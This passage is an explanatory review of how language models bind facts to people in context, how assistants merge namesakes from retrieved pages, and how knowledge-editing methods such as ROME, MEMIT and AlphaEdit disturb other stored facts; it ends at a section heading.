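The number of pairs a model can keep track of varies widely. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, listed arbitrary pairs, added distracting text and asked about one of the pairs. They recorded the number of pairs at which recall fell below the midpoint between the model's score for a single pair and chance. Across 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the most their test could measure. Model size predicted it poorly in some families. Pythia models, for example, stayed between 3 and 6 across a 29-fold range of sizes. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for models with newer ones. These figures don't establish the limits of today's leading models, which are far larger.

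A model that gives the wrong pairing may still have the right one internally. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained simple classifiers to read the correct pairing from a model's internal vector at the end of the question. Each text contained eight pairs, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On the questions the models answered wrongly, the classifiers were right about 32% of the time on average.

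The researchers also pushed the internal vector towards the classifier's answer whenever it disagreed with the model's. In a separate set of tests with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points, but it made between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers wrong. Some binding errors therefore arise while the model is producing its answer, after it has correctly worked out who goes with what. However, the classifiers also failed on most of the questions the models got wrong. In those cases, the model may have lost the pairing earlier or stored it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

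### How the tags emerge in training

Models learn these tags during training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when the tags develop. One task worked like completing "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in fresh pairings, so a network could not succeed by memorising which attribute usually went with which name.

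To test for tags, the researchers subtracted the average vector for "first pair" at the final name and added the one for "second pair", or the reverse. If the network relied on tags, it should then give the other person's attribute. With varied training data, it did so 100% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when every token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens. With larger vocabularies, the rate was at or near 100%.

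A network without tags may still give correct answers. In a related task about abstract patterns, networks trained on less varied data scored almost perfectly on familiar material, but the equivalent intervention had almost no effect on them. They had learned shortcuts based on which tokens usually played which role. When the vocabulary was small, they failed if the researchers reversed those roles. A network can therefore do well on ordinary tests while using a method that fails on unusual text.

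A plain network of MLP layers with no attention also reached 100% on the binding test, so the transformer design is not essential. Varied data seems to matter more than architecture, at least for small networks and artificial tasks. Large language models train on extremely varied text, which may be why tags are so common in them.

### When both people have the same name

In most of these experiments, everyone has a different name. Tags can still work when two people share a name, if something else in the text distinguishes them. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's variations, the prompt assigned hobbies to a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan. The model was right every time when asked what Carol from Italy liked, and swapping the tags made it give the other Carol's hobby.

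Unlike that question, which specified which Carol was meant, a question about "Marit Castellow" could refer to either the volcanologist or the accountant. If a prompt contains one fact about each, the model can give the two facts separate tags, but the name in the question matches both.

A harder problem arises when the texts don't indicate whether they concern one person or two. Historians often face this problem, and Chen and Zhang (2026) built a test of it from records of the Mongol world in *When Names Cross Scripts*. Two of the records, for instance, name an Oghul Qaimish but refer to different people. For each pair of mentions, a model had to say whether they referred to the same person or different people, or decline to decide. Chen and Zhang tested three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

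Five pairs were different people with identical names. Every model scored 0 out of 5 on these pairs when given only the names. With a short description of each person based on the historical sources, the models got 24 of the 25 decisions right and declined to make the other.

The scoring counted "can't tell" as wrong, so the zeros don't mean that all five models merged the people. When they saw only names, the four commercial models declined to decide on 65–95% of the 108 pairs that had such descriptions. Qwen3-8B never declined, so it must have merged all five pairs of namesakes.

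Declining was the sensible response. Two identical names are the same input whether they belong to one person or two, so a model can't tell the cases apart by comparing names. It needs other information, such as dates, relatives, offices and places. On the 108 pairs, accuracy with names alone ranged from 5% to 75%, mostly depending on how often each model guessed. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% with both names and descriptions, and from 81% to 94% with descriptions alone.

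Seeing the names seemed to make Qwen3-8B less accurate. It got 94% of the pairs right from the descriptions alone and 88% when it also saw the names, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But all 13 errors it made with the names merged two different people, and it had told ten of those pairs apart without them. In four of the 13 cases, its written explanation included a conflict between the two lives, but it still treated them as one person.

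The high scores come from favourable conditions. Only five pairs had identical names, and the researchers included a pair only if they could find suitable evidence about both mentions. Evidence can also mislead if it consists of things the two people have in common. *Beyond coauthorship*, a 2026 study of transportation research, describes how two Claude models judged Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim to be one researcher. The two shared coauthors, which is weaker evidence than a birth date would have been, and both models overlooked the difference between their given names.

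### Two true statements, one false biography

Search-based assistants run into the same problem whenever a search for a name returns pages about different people. Suppose a festival organiser asks an assistant to introduce one of the speakers, Marit Castellow. The assistant searches the web and adds two pages to its prompt. A publisher's page describes Marit Castellow as a volcanologist living in Catania who has written a history of Etna. An old newspaper report states that a court in Leeds convicted Marit Castellow of fraud in 2009. Both pages are accurate. The assistant writes:

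"Marit Castellow is a volcanologist and the author of a history of Etna. In 2009, a court in Leeds convicted her of fraud."

The word "her" makes the second sentence false. The model may have bound the facts correctly within each page, since the publisher's page links the book to one Castellow and the newspaper links the conviction to the other. The mistake was treating the two Castellows as one person, and neither page contained a warning that they were different people. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately could find a reliable source for both and miss the error.

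*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows how to elicit biographies of this kind, in which each claim is true but the claims are about different people. Its test set has 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average. Usually many more people share a name, because most people have no Wikipedia entry. *AmbigDocs* (2024) describes a milder version of the error, the *merged answer*, which lists several answers without saying which namesake each one belongs to.

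Correcting the model's stored knowledge would not prevent the false biography. Suppose the weights already contain an accurate account of the volcanologist, and the assistant answers all ten questions about her correctly with search switched off, so there is no false fact to correct. When search is on, the newspaper report still enters the prompt, and the assistant is supposed to supplement its stored knowledge with retrieved pages. Because the stored account doesn't mention a conviction, the one in the report looks like new information about her rather than a contradiction.

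Stored knowledge could help in a different way if the model had learned about both women. It might then tell them apart because the volcanologist was living in Catania while the accountant was on trial in Leeds. But this would require training the model on facts about the accountant rather than correcting any about the volcanologist, which is impractical for the many private people who share a name. Asking the newspaper for a correction wouldn't work either, because its report is true.

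It is better to intervene before the pages reach the model. *mimeo* (2026) describes a system that compiles an expert's public work for AI agents. Before gathering sources, the system runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user chooses one, and if no user is present, the system stops until someone specifies the person. This probably works better for a famous economist who shares a name with a basketball coach than for two obscure people with the same name, because a single search may find only one of the two.

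An assistant could also avoid combining the retrieved pages until a distinguishing detail, such as a date or workplace, connected them. In Castellow's case, it would introduce the volcanologist without mentioning the conviction, or ask the organiser whether the two women were the same person.

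## How editing one fact changes the stored record of the person

If a false fact comes from a model's weights, correcting its search results doesn't help. The developer could retrain the model on corrected text, but that is very expensive when only one birthplace needs to change. *Knowledge editing* instead changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a chosen factual question. For Model A, an edit would replace "Scarborough" with "Whitby" and ideally leave the other nine answers about Marit Castellow unchanged.

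The best-known editing methods are good at changing the answer to a single question about a person but much worse at preserving what else the model has learned about them. This weakness follows from the methods' formulas.

### How ROME writes a fact

Many current methods descend from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. Next they scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the scrambled run, restoring one piece of the original activity at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

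Across 1,000 facts, scrambling the name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the name's last token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points. MLP layers contributed far more at that position than attention did. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' account that a model builds its description of a subject at the end of the name.

ROME edits one of these MLP layers, treating part of it as a lookup table. The layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into an intermediate vector, the *key* k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the layer's output, the *value* v, so that Wk = v. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) The edit has three steps:

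1. Compute the key. The method runs the name through the model after about 50 short random texts, records the intermediate vector at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average.
2. Find the value. The method searches for an output vector v that would make the model complete "Marit Castellow was born in" with "Whitby". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Marit Castellow is a".
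3. Change W so that the key k now produces the value v.

The third step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. Wk is the layer's current output for the name, so v − Wk is the change the edit must make. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer produces for a large sample of Wikipedia text, including the directions that many of them share. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator of L is a single number that scales the edit so that W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

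### The address is the person

The formula also determines what happens to every other key. For any key q, the layer's output changes by:

W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change always points in the direction v − Wk, and only its size depends on q. The fraction on the right equals 1 when q is the edited key and is close to 0 when q has little in common with that key.

As a toy example, suppose each key has just two numbers. The first is around 10 for nearly every name and the second is usually around 1 in size, so C has a weight of 100 for the first direction and 1 for the second. If Castellow's key k is (10, 2), kᵀC⁻¹k is 100/100 + 4/1, or 5. Replacing the second k with a stranger's key, (10, 0), gives 1, so the edit changes the output for the stranger by a fifth as much as for Castellow. Castellow's own name in a slightly different context, with the key (9, 2), gives 4.9,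 or 98% of the full change. Without C, the stranger would get 96% of the change, because the first number, which nearly all names share, would make up most of the total.

Keys in real models behave similarly. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between keys in Qwen2.5-7B. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The subject's keys had similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 when the same fact was phrased as a statement, a question or an instruction. Keys for different subjects had a similarity of about 0.04.

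A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the key at "Castellow" is the same whatever question follows the name. The edit therefore applies the full change, v − Wk, to prompts about her job or her medal too, although the editor wanted to change only her birthplace.

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes the key in these methods as encoding the entity, and the value as encoding the relation and the attribute. Editing is therefore "targeted" only in a limited sense, because the method changes a chosen fact but uses the person's name, as it appears in context, to locate the change. Correcting the volcanologist's birthplace would also change the vector for the accountant who shares her name, unless earlier words in the prompt made their keys sufficiently different.

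### Two corrections to one person

Model A needs one edit, but Model B has six false facts about Castellow. Correcting them separately means writing six values to the same address.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. In each layer, MEMIT changes W by:

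Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of R are the changes wanted at those keys. C is again a summary of ordinary keys, but it is now multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the method protects existing associations, typically 15,000.

ROME and MEMIT also differ in how strictly they impose new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the key to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over all the edits. If two edits need different outputs from the same key, MEMIT's update is a compromise between them.

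MEMIT's definition of a valid batch rules out direct contradictions, such as making Michael Jordan play both baseball and soccer. It allows two different facts about one person, and these conflict too. Suppose an editor wants to correct Castellow's birthplace, which requires a change r₁, and her occupation, which requires r₂. Both facts have the same key k, so KKᵀ = 2kkᵀ and RKᵀ = (r₁ + r₂)kᵀ. The output for her name then changes by:

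Δk = (r₁ + r₂) × kᵀ(C + 2kkᵀ)⁻¹k

A standard identity for inverting such matrices, the Sherman–Morrison formula, simplifies this to:

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) × a / (1 + 2a), where a = kᵀC⁻¹k

The number a measures how strong the key is relative to the protection for existing associations. As a grows, the fraction approaches one half, and the result approaches the average of r₁ and r₂. A single edit would produce r₁ × a / (1 + a), which correctly approaches r₁.

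Let a be 10, r₁ be (10, 0) and r₂ be (0, 10). The birthplace edit alone would change the output by (9.1, 0), which is close to the intended (10, 0). The two edits together change it by (4.8, 4.8), so each correction gets about half the change it needs, plus an equally large change meant for the other question. With all six corrections for Model B, each would get only 16% of its intended change. Spreading the edits over several layers doesn't solve this, because the two facts share a vector in every layer, and each layer moves it towards the same average.

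The derivation doesn't guarantee that both edits fail, since half a push may be enough to change an answer. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this in *MEMIT-Merge* with 100 false facts about a single "John Smith" and a matching set that had the same relations and answers but a different name for each fact. Batch size made almost no difference to MEMIT's success rate when the names differed, but when every fact was about John Smith, the rate dropped sharply at two facts per batch and fell below 50% at ten. The table shows the success rates for batches of 100.

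| Model | MEMIT, 100 names | MEMIT, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J-6B | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Two further results suggest that identical keys are the cause. Among batches whose keys differed, those with more similar keys had lower success rates. Constrained fine-tuning, which updates the weights by ordinary training and doesn't use a key for the subject, generally did no worse with one name than with a hundred.

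In the same experiment, MEMIT left 98–100% of unrelated facts unchanged in the John Smith batches, compared with 82–93% in the batches with different names. This was probably because most of the John Smith edits had failed and so barely changed the model, not because MEMIT was more precise.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose MEMIT-Merge, which searches for one value per person instead of one per fact. For John Smith, it looks for a single vector v that makes the model answer all the questions about him correctly. Such a vector can exist because later attention layers extract different attributes from it depending on the question. At batch sizes where MEMIT's success rate fell to around 50%, MEMIT-Merge stayed above 90%, although the table shows that it also performs poorly with 100 facts.

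These merged edits are fragile. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the edited values to find how much would make the model answer wrongly. For isolated facts, the limit was a noise vector with a length of about 93, but for several facts about one subject it was only about 23. Phrasing the question as an instruction rather than a statement moved the output by about 26 on average, which exceeds the lower limit. C⁻¹ makes the problem worse because, although it helps separate different people's keys, it also magnifies small differences between keys for the same person.

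Their own method, RoSE, leaves out C and computes each value from several phrasings of the question. When they used instructions to ask about the edited facts, RoSE succeeded about 87% of the time on two models, compared with about 75% for MEMIT-Merge. Its success rate fell to 64–67% on paraphrased questions. RoSE also needs all the corrections to a person in advance, which is unrealistic if Castellow discovers one error in March and another in June.

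### Corrections that arrive one after another

Using ROME in March and again in June would cause a different problem. The March edit makes Castellow's key produce a value v₁, and the June edit makes the same key produce exactly v₂ instead. The formula doesn't preserve v₁, so the first correction survives only if the search for v₂ happens to retain it.

In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran sequences of edits in which the first and last edits concerned either the same subject or different subjects. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET, the first edit did much worse when the last one concerned the same subject. In a separate test with two MEMIT edits, when both concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1 and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

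Standard tests rarely detect this, because they rarely edit more than one fact about the same subject. The common benchmark CounterFact contains 21,919 edits to 20,391 subjects, or about 1.1 each. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts per subject. In a pilot study, they kept the total number of edits fixed while increasing the number per subject from one to three. The edits became less successful, but the model's answers about other subjects and its general fluency were no worse, so a developer who checked only those two things would miss the problem.

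A later method, AlphaEdit, adds stronger protection for existing knowledge, but the protection applies to keys and not to individual facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that those keys hardly use. They then restrict every edit to those directions with a projection matrix P:

Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small and the calculation stable. Because P cancels the protected keys, the edited layer still gives the same output for them. After 2,000 sequential edits, Llama-3-8B assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main results. They found that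 performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that the method's advantage was uneven on newer models.

This protection can't preserve Castellow's other facts while the editor changes one of them, because they all share her key. If her key were among the protected ones, P would cancel it and the edit would do nothing. The term for earlier edits also penalises correcting a second fact about her, because Kₚ already contains her key. By the same algebra as before, the output for her name moves at most halfway from v₁ to v₂. *BetaEdit* (2026), which builds on this approach, lists several edits to one subject among the cases that break its assumption that edits don't conflict. In the instruction test by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit succeeded 64% of the time on a Qwen model but only 34% on a Llama model, slightly below MEMIT's 36%.

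### Damage to facts that nobody edited

A single edit can change answers to other questions about the same subject. Wang, Tang and colleagues (*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, 2025) made one edit at a time to GPT-J, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. They then asked about an unrelated attribute, such as the tower's colour, and checked whether the model still assigned the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. They also asked about the location of other places, such as the Louvre.

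| Method | Unrelated facts about the edited subject | Same kind of fact about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| ROME | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| MEMIT | 17.4% | 82.5% |
| PMET | 27.7% | 81.5% |

One would expect this difference between the columns if the subject is the address. Most other subjects have different keys, so the edits hardly affected them. The edited subject's attributes share its key, and after a ROME edit the model usually gave "New York" a higher probability than the true answer for the tower's colour. However, the test compares only two answers, and in ordinary use the model might have given a third.

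Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for people in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. They built SeeSAW-CF, a set of 3,516 edits to people's gender, field of work, citizenship, place of birth or native language. After editing one attribute, they checked whether the model still ranked the correct value of another attribute first. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy before and after three kinds of edit. MEND, unlike MEMIT, uses a second network to generate the weight changes.

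| Edited attribute | Tested attribute | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Work | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Place of birth | Work | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | Work | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Work | Citizenship | 28% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Citizenship | Gender | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Changing a person's gender with MEMIT removed about 70% of GPT-J's correct answers about the person's work, although neither fact implies the other. Measured in percentage points, the drop was larger in Llama 2 and two Mistral models (31 to 33 points), but only 6 points in the chat version of Llama 2. Editing other facts barely affected answers about gender, perhaps because there were only two options and a first name often indicates gender. GPT-J's accuracy on work was low even before the edits, so the table is weak evidence of how well firmly established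 facts survive.

Editing facts about one person also damaged some of what the models stored about other people, and the damage differed by demographic group. After MEMIT edits to unrelated people, one Mistral model became less confident in the correct answer for 33% of the combinations of racial group and attribute. The figure was 26% for geographic origin and 37.5% for gender, though the latter is only three of eight combinations. Across the models, the edits most affected Black, East Asian and Jewish people among the racial groups. With MEND, editing a random person's citizenship lowered the model's confidence in the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. It had less effect for citizens of North American countries, whatever their race.

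The edits also changed how the model described people in longer texts. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J had written before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after gender edits, most of which changed men to women. They also found more xenophobia and racism after citizenship edits, most of which gave Europeans the citizenship of countries in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. After an edit to the physicist Arthur Schawlow's gender, the model described him as "a female cat". After an edit made the mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, it described him as a legal concept that had emerged after the Holocaust. Both edits targeted a single attribute, but they produced clear identity errors because the model no longer described a person.

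Such extreme cases may be rare. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) roughly measured the typical change. They had GPT-J complete prompts such as "Leonhard Euler is" before and after an edit, and scored how similar the wording of the two texts was. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model scored 40.5. Replacing the entity with a different one that already had the new attribute scored 7.5. Editing with ROME scored 27.0, so a typical edited subject was still recognisable but had changed more than the new fact alone seemed to require.

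Their own method, REMEDI, scored 24.8. It adds a vector to the entity's representation while the model is running, without changing the weights. When they used it to change Euler's field to opera, the model described a composer who was born in Venice and had studied in Rome. Those details suit an opera composer but don't follow from the edit, because Euler could have composed operas and still been born in Switzerland. The change resembles Model B's error, in which several wrong answers all fit a different person.

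### What limits the damage

Even if every question about a person gets the full change, some of the other answers can survive, and one safeguard is the constraint on v. ROME's search penalises changes to how the model continues "Marit Castellow is a", so it favours values of v for which the model still calls her a volcanologist. But this phrase mostly elicits a person's occupation or nationality, so a value could satisfy the constraint and still alter what the model has stored about her spouse or criminal record.

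Park and colleagues constrain the value more tightly. Their method looks for two directions in the residual stream, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that makes the old answer more likely, and swaps how far the vector extends along each. If Castellow's vector measured 9 in the direction for "Scarborough" and 2 in the direction for "Whitby", the edit would make these 2 and 9 and leave everything at right angles to them unchanged. The method also removes from the key any components that many entities share, so that the edit affects fewer other people. In experiments on three models, it preserved unedited knowledge much better than AlphaEdit. But the standard benchmarks they used mainly test facts about other subjects, so the results don't show how much of the edited person's own record survives.

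The other safeguard is that attention reads out attributes selectively. When a model is asked about Castellow's medal, a new birthplace stored in the same vector should not affect the answer. MEMIT-Merge depends on this selectivity.

An edit can weaken this safeguard as well. Wang and colleagues found that after an edit, some attention heads focused too heavily on the last token of the subject's name. The more the most affected heads did this, the more likely the model was to give the inserted answer to an unrelated question. Restoring the original attention pattern in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54% in one test and 90% in another. Penalising such shifts in attention during the edit also preserved more of the unrelated facts, while the edit worked almost as well.

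A more fundamental solution would be to change the key used to store each edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that most methods still anchor their edits to the subject, and that edits to the same subject still interfere with and overwrite one another. An editor could instead compute the key at the last token of the whole prompt, after the model has processed both "Castellow" and "was born in", so the key would depend on the relation too. *BetaEdit* tested this on a Llama 3 model. Only 54.7% of edits succeeded after 300 in sequence, and by 2,000 the model was effectively corrupted. With keys taken from the subject's name, the same method could handle 10,000 edits. One likely reason is that prompts about different people often end in the same words, such as "was born in", which would make their keys at that position more alike.

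## Which other facts and people an edit disturbs

Suppose a developer edits Model B so that it gives Marit Castellow's birthplace as Whitby instead of Bradford. The model should then also place her birth in North Yorkshire instead of West Yorkshire, and include her in a list of scientists from Whitby. Its answers about her medal and her spouse should stay the same, and so should everything it has learned about other people.

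A *ripple effect* is a change in other facts that follows, or should follow, from editing one fact. An edit can fail by leaving dependent facts unchanged or by altering independent ones. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to measure damage unless the developer first decides which answers should have changed.

### One new sibling, six tests

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) proposed six criteria that researchers were still using in 2026. Their running example is a false edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

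| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling, because the relation works both ways |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has Carminowe as a sibling |
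| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the new fact (e, r, o*), e is Prince and o* is Carminowe. Compositionality I goes from e to o*, then to another fact about o*. Compositionality II starts with something else that leads to e, here a record label, and then goes to o*. Preservation applies only to relations with several right answers, such as siblings or awards.

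The researchers built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that falsify random facts and 1,000 that falsify facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact. The researchers wrote the logical rules by hand for 54 relations. They scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and they used only questions the model could answer before the edit.

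The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants a correction, because it covers questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit and whose answers should not have changed. After the edit, the model got more than 60% of them wrong. Larger models did better overall. Some related facts were harder to get right when the subject was popular. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers suggest this is because more facts depend on each fact about a popular subject.

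In a sample of 200 errors where ROME edits to LLaMA failed to carry over, the model repeated its old answer in only 20.5%. It declined to answer in 45%, with phrases like "a mystery", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. Leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked much better, beating ROME on LLaMA by an average of 29 percentage points. But this method works only while the sentence is in the prompt.

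Subject aliasing was an exception, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. It is also the most direct test of identity, because it asks for the edited fact itself and changes only the name. A model that fails it probably doesn't connect both names with one person, whereas a wrong answer about the professions of Prince's siblings might come from faulty reasoning. If Castellow had published her early papers as Marit Holm, a model whose correction failed this test would still give the false birthplace to anyone who asked about Holm.

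High aliasing scores are only partly reassuring, because some aliases contain the shorter name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does, and are probably easier than a maiden name. None of the six criteria covers the opposite error, in which an edit to one person also changes the answers about a namesake. A model that had merged the two Castellows could answer every aliasing question correctly and still wrongly give the accountant's birthplace as Whitby.

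### When the right ripple is undefined

These criteria assume that someone can say what should follow from an edit, which can be difficult. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the winner of basketball's 1998 most valuable player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. Should the model then conclude that Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, missed the finals that year, or that Miller played for the Bulls? Should the slogan "Be like Mike" become "Be like Reggie"?

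Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect this to the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs when they learn something new. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which editors rarely check, and on context that the edit leaves out. "Castellow lives in Leeds" could mean that she moved there from Catania or that she never lived in Catania.

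Even the Prince example has this problem. Relation specificity requires his mother to stay the same, but one of Cohen and colleagues' rules is that siblings share a mother. If the model has learned that Carminowe had a different mother, it could change either man's mother or make them half-brothers, and nothing in the edit favors one solution over the others.

The objection is strongest against false edits, which benchmarks often use because they are easy to generate. After a genuine correction, everything else the model says about Castellow should match her actual life, but the developer may not know enough about her life to work out what the model should say. If the model had explained her move to Catania as an escape from the scandal of a false fraud conviction, removing the conviction would not supply the real reason for the move. Someone would have to find that out.

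A benchmark can still test consequences that hold on any reasonable reading of the edit, such as that if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling. It can also test facts that no reading would change. Researchers can also create an artificial setting where the right answers can be computed. Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts and trained a small transformer on them from scratch. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to compute the exact probability that a rational reasoner would assign to each related statement after an edit. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these.

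The choice of questions can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a change to MEMIT made more edits succeed but appeared to reduce logical generalization. RippleEdits scores only successful edits, so the two versions were tested on different sets of questions. On edits that succeeded with both versions, their logical generalization scores were the same.

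*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that common measures of whether other facts stay the same compare the edited model's answers with known true answers. Checking only for the true answer misses any change from one wrong answer to another. This matters for little-known people, because a model may have many facts about them wrong before the edit.

### Predicting where an edit will spread

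A developer can't check every fact after an edit, so it would help to know in advance which ones are at risk. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, reasoned that facts stored in similar weights should change together. For each fact, they calculated the *gradient* of the answer's probability, which indicates how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower it. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity of two gradients:

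GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y))

In tests with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the correlation between GradSim and how well the desired changes followed from an edit was as high as 0.85.

GradSim also helps explain some odd failures. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he spoke, and the gradient for the edited fact was closer to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". In a bilingual model, edits in one language often failed to carry over to the other, and the gradients for the two languages had almost no similarity.

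But GradSim did not correlate significantly with changes to facts that should have stayed the same. It may therefore help a developer predict how far a correction will spread, but not which other facts it will wrongly change.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict the unintended changes an edit causes, including those to unrelated people. Their method, CLaRE, uses the model's activations instead of gradients. For each fact, it takes the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject's name, from the last of the layers thought to be critical for recalling facts. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their vectors. If two prompts both begin with "Marit Castellow", the score is 1 whatever follows the name, because both prompts have the same vector at that point.

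The researchers collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they selected 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and one to monitor. They applied five editing methods and measured how much each edit changed the model's output for the monitored fact. The rank correlation between CLaRE's scores and these changes ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The average relative improvement was 62.2%, and CLaRE was about 2.7 times as fast.

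These figures may overstate how useful CLaRE would be in practice. The researchers chose pairs with a wide range of effects, which are easier to rank than pairs with similar effects. They also measured shifts in the model's output scores, which don't always change the answer. The paper's layer-by-layer analysis gives lower correlations for Llama 3, about 0.62 to 0.71. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Some other property of the facts might affect both the similarity of their vectors and their vulnerability to edits.

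CLaRE's scores suggest that editing a fact about one person can put facts about unconnected people at risk. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, more than any other fact in the collection. The four facts with the next-highest counts were about Audrey Hepburn and Mark Wahlberg, also film actors. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected facts about different subjects. A developer could use such clusters to choose which facts to protect or test, but the researchers have not yet shown that protecting these facts reduces the damage.

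### Editing a fact together with its neighbours

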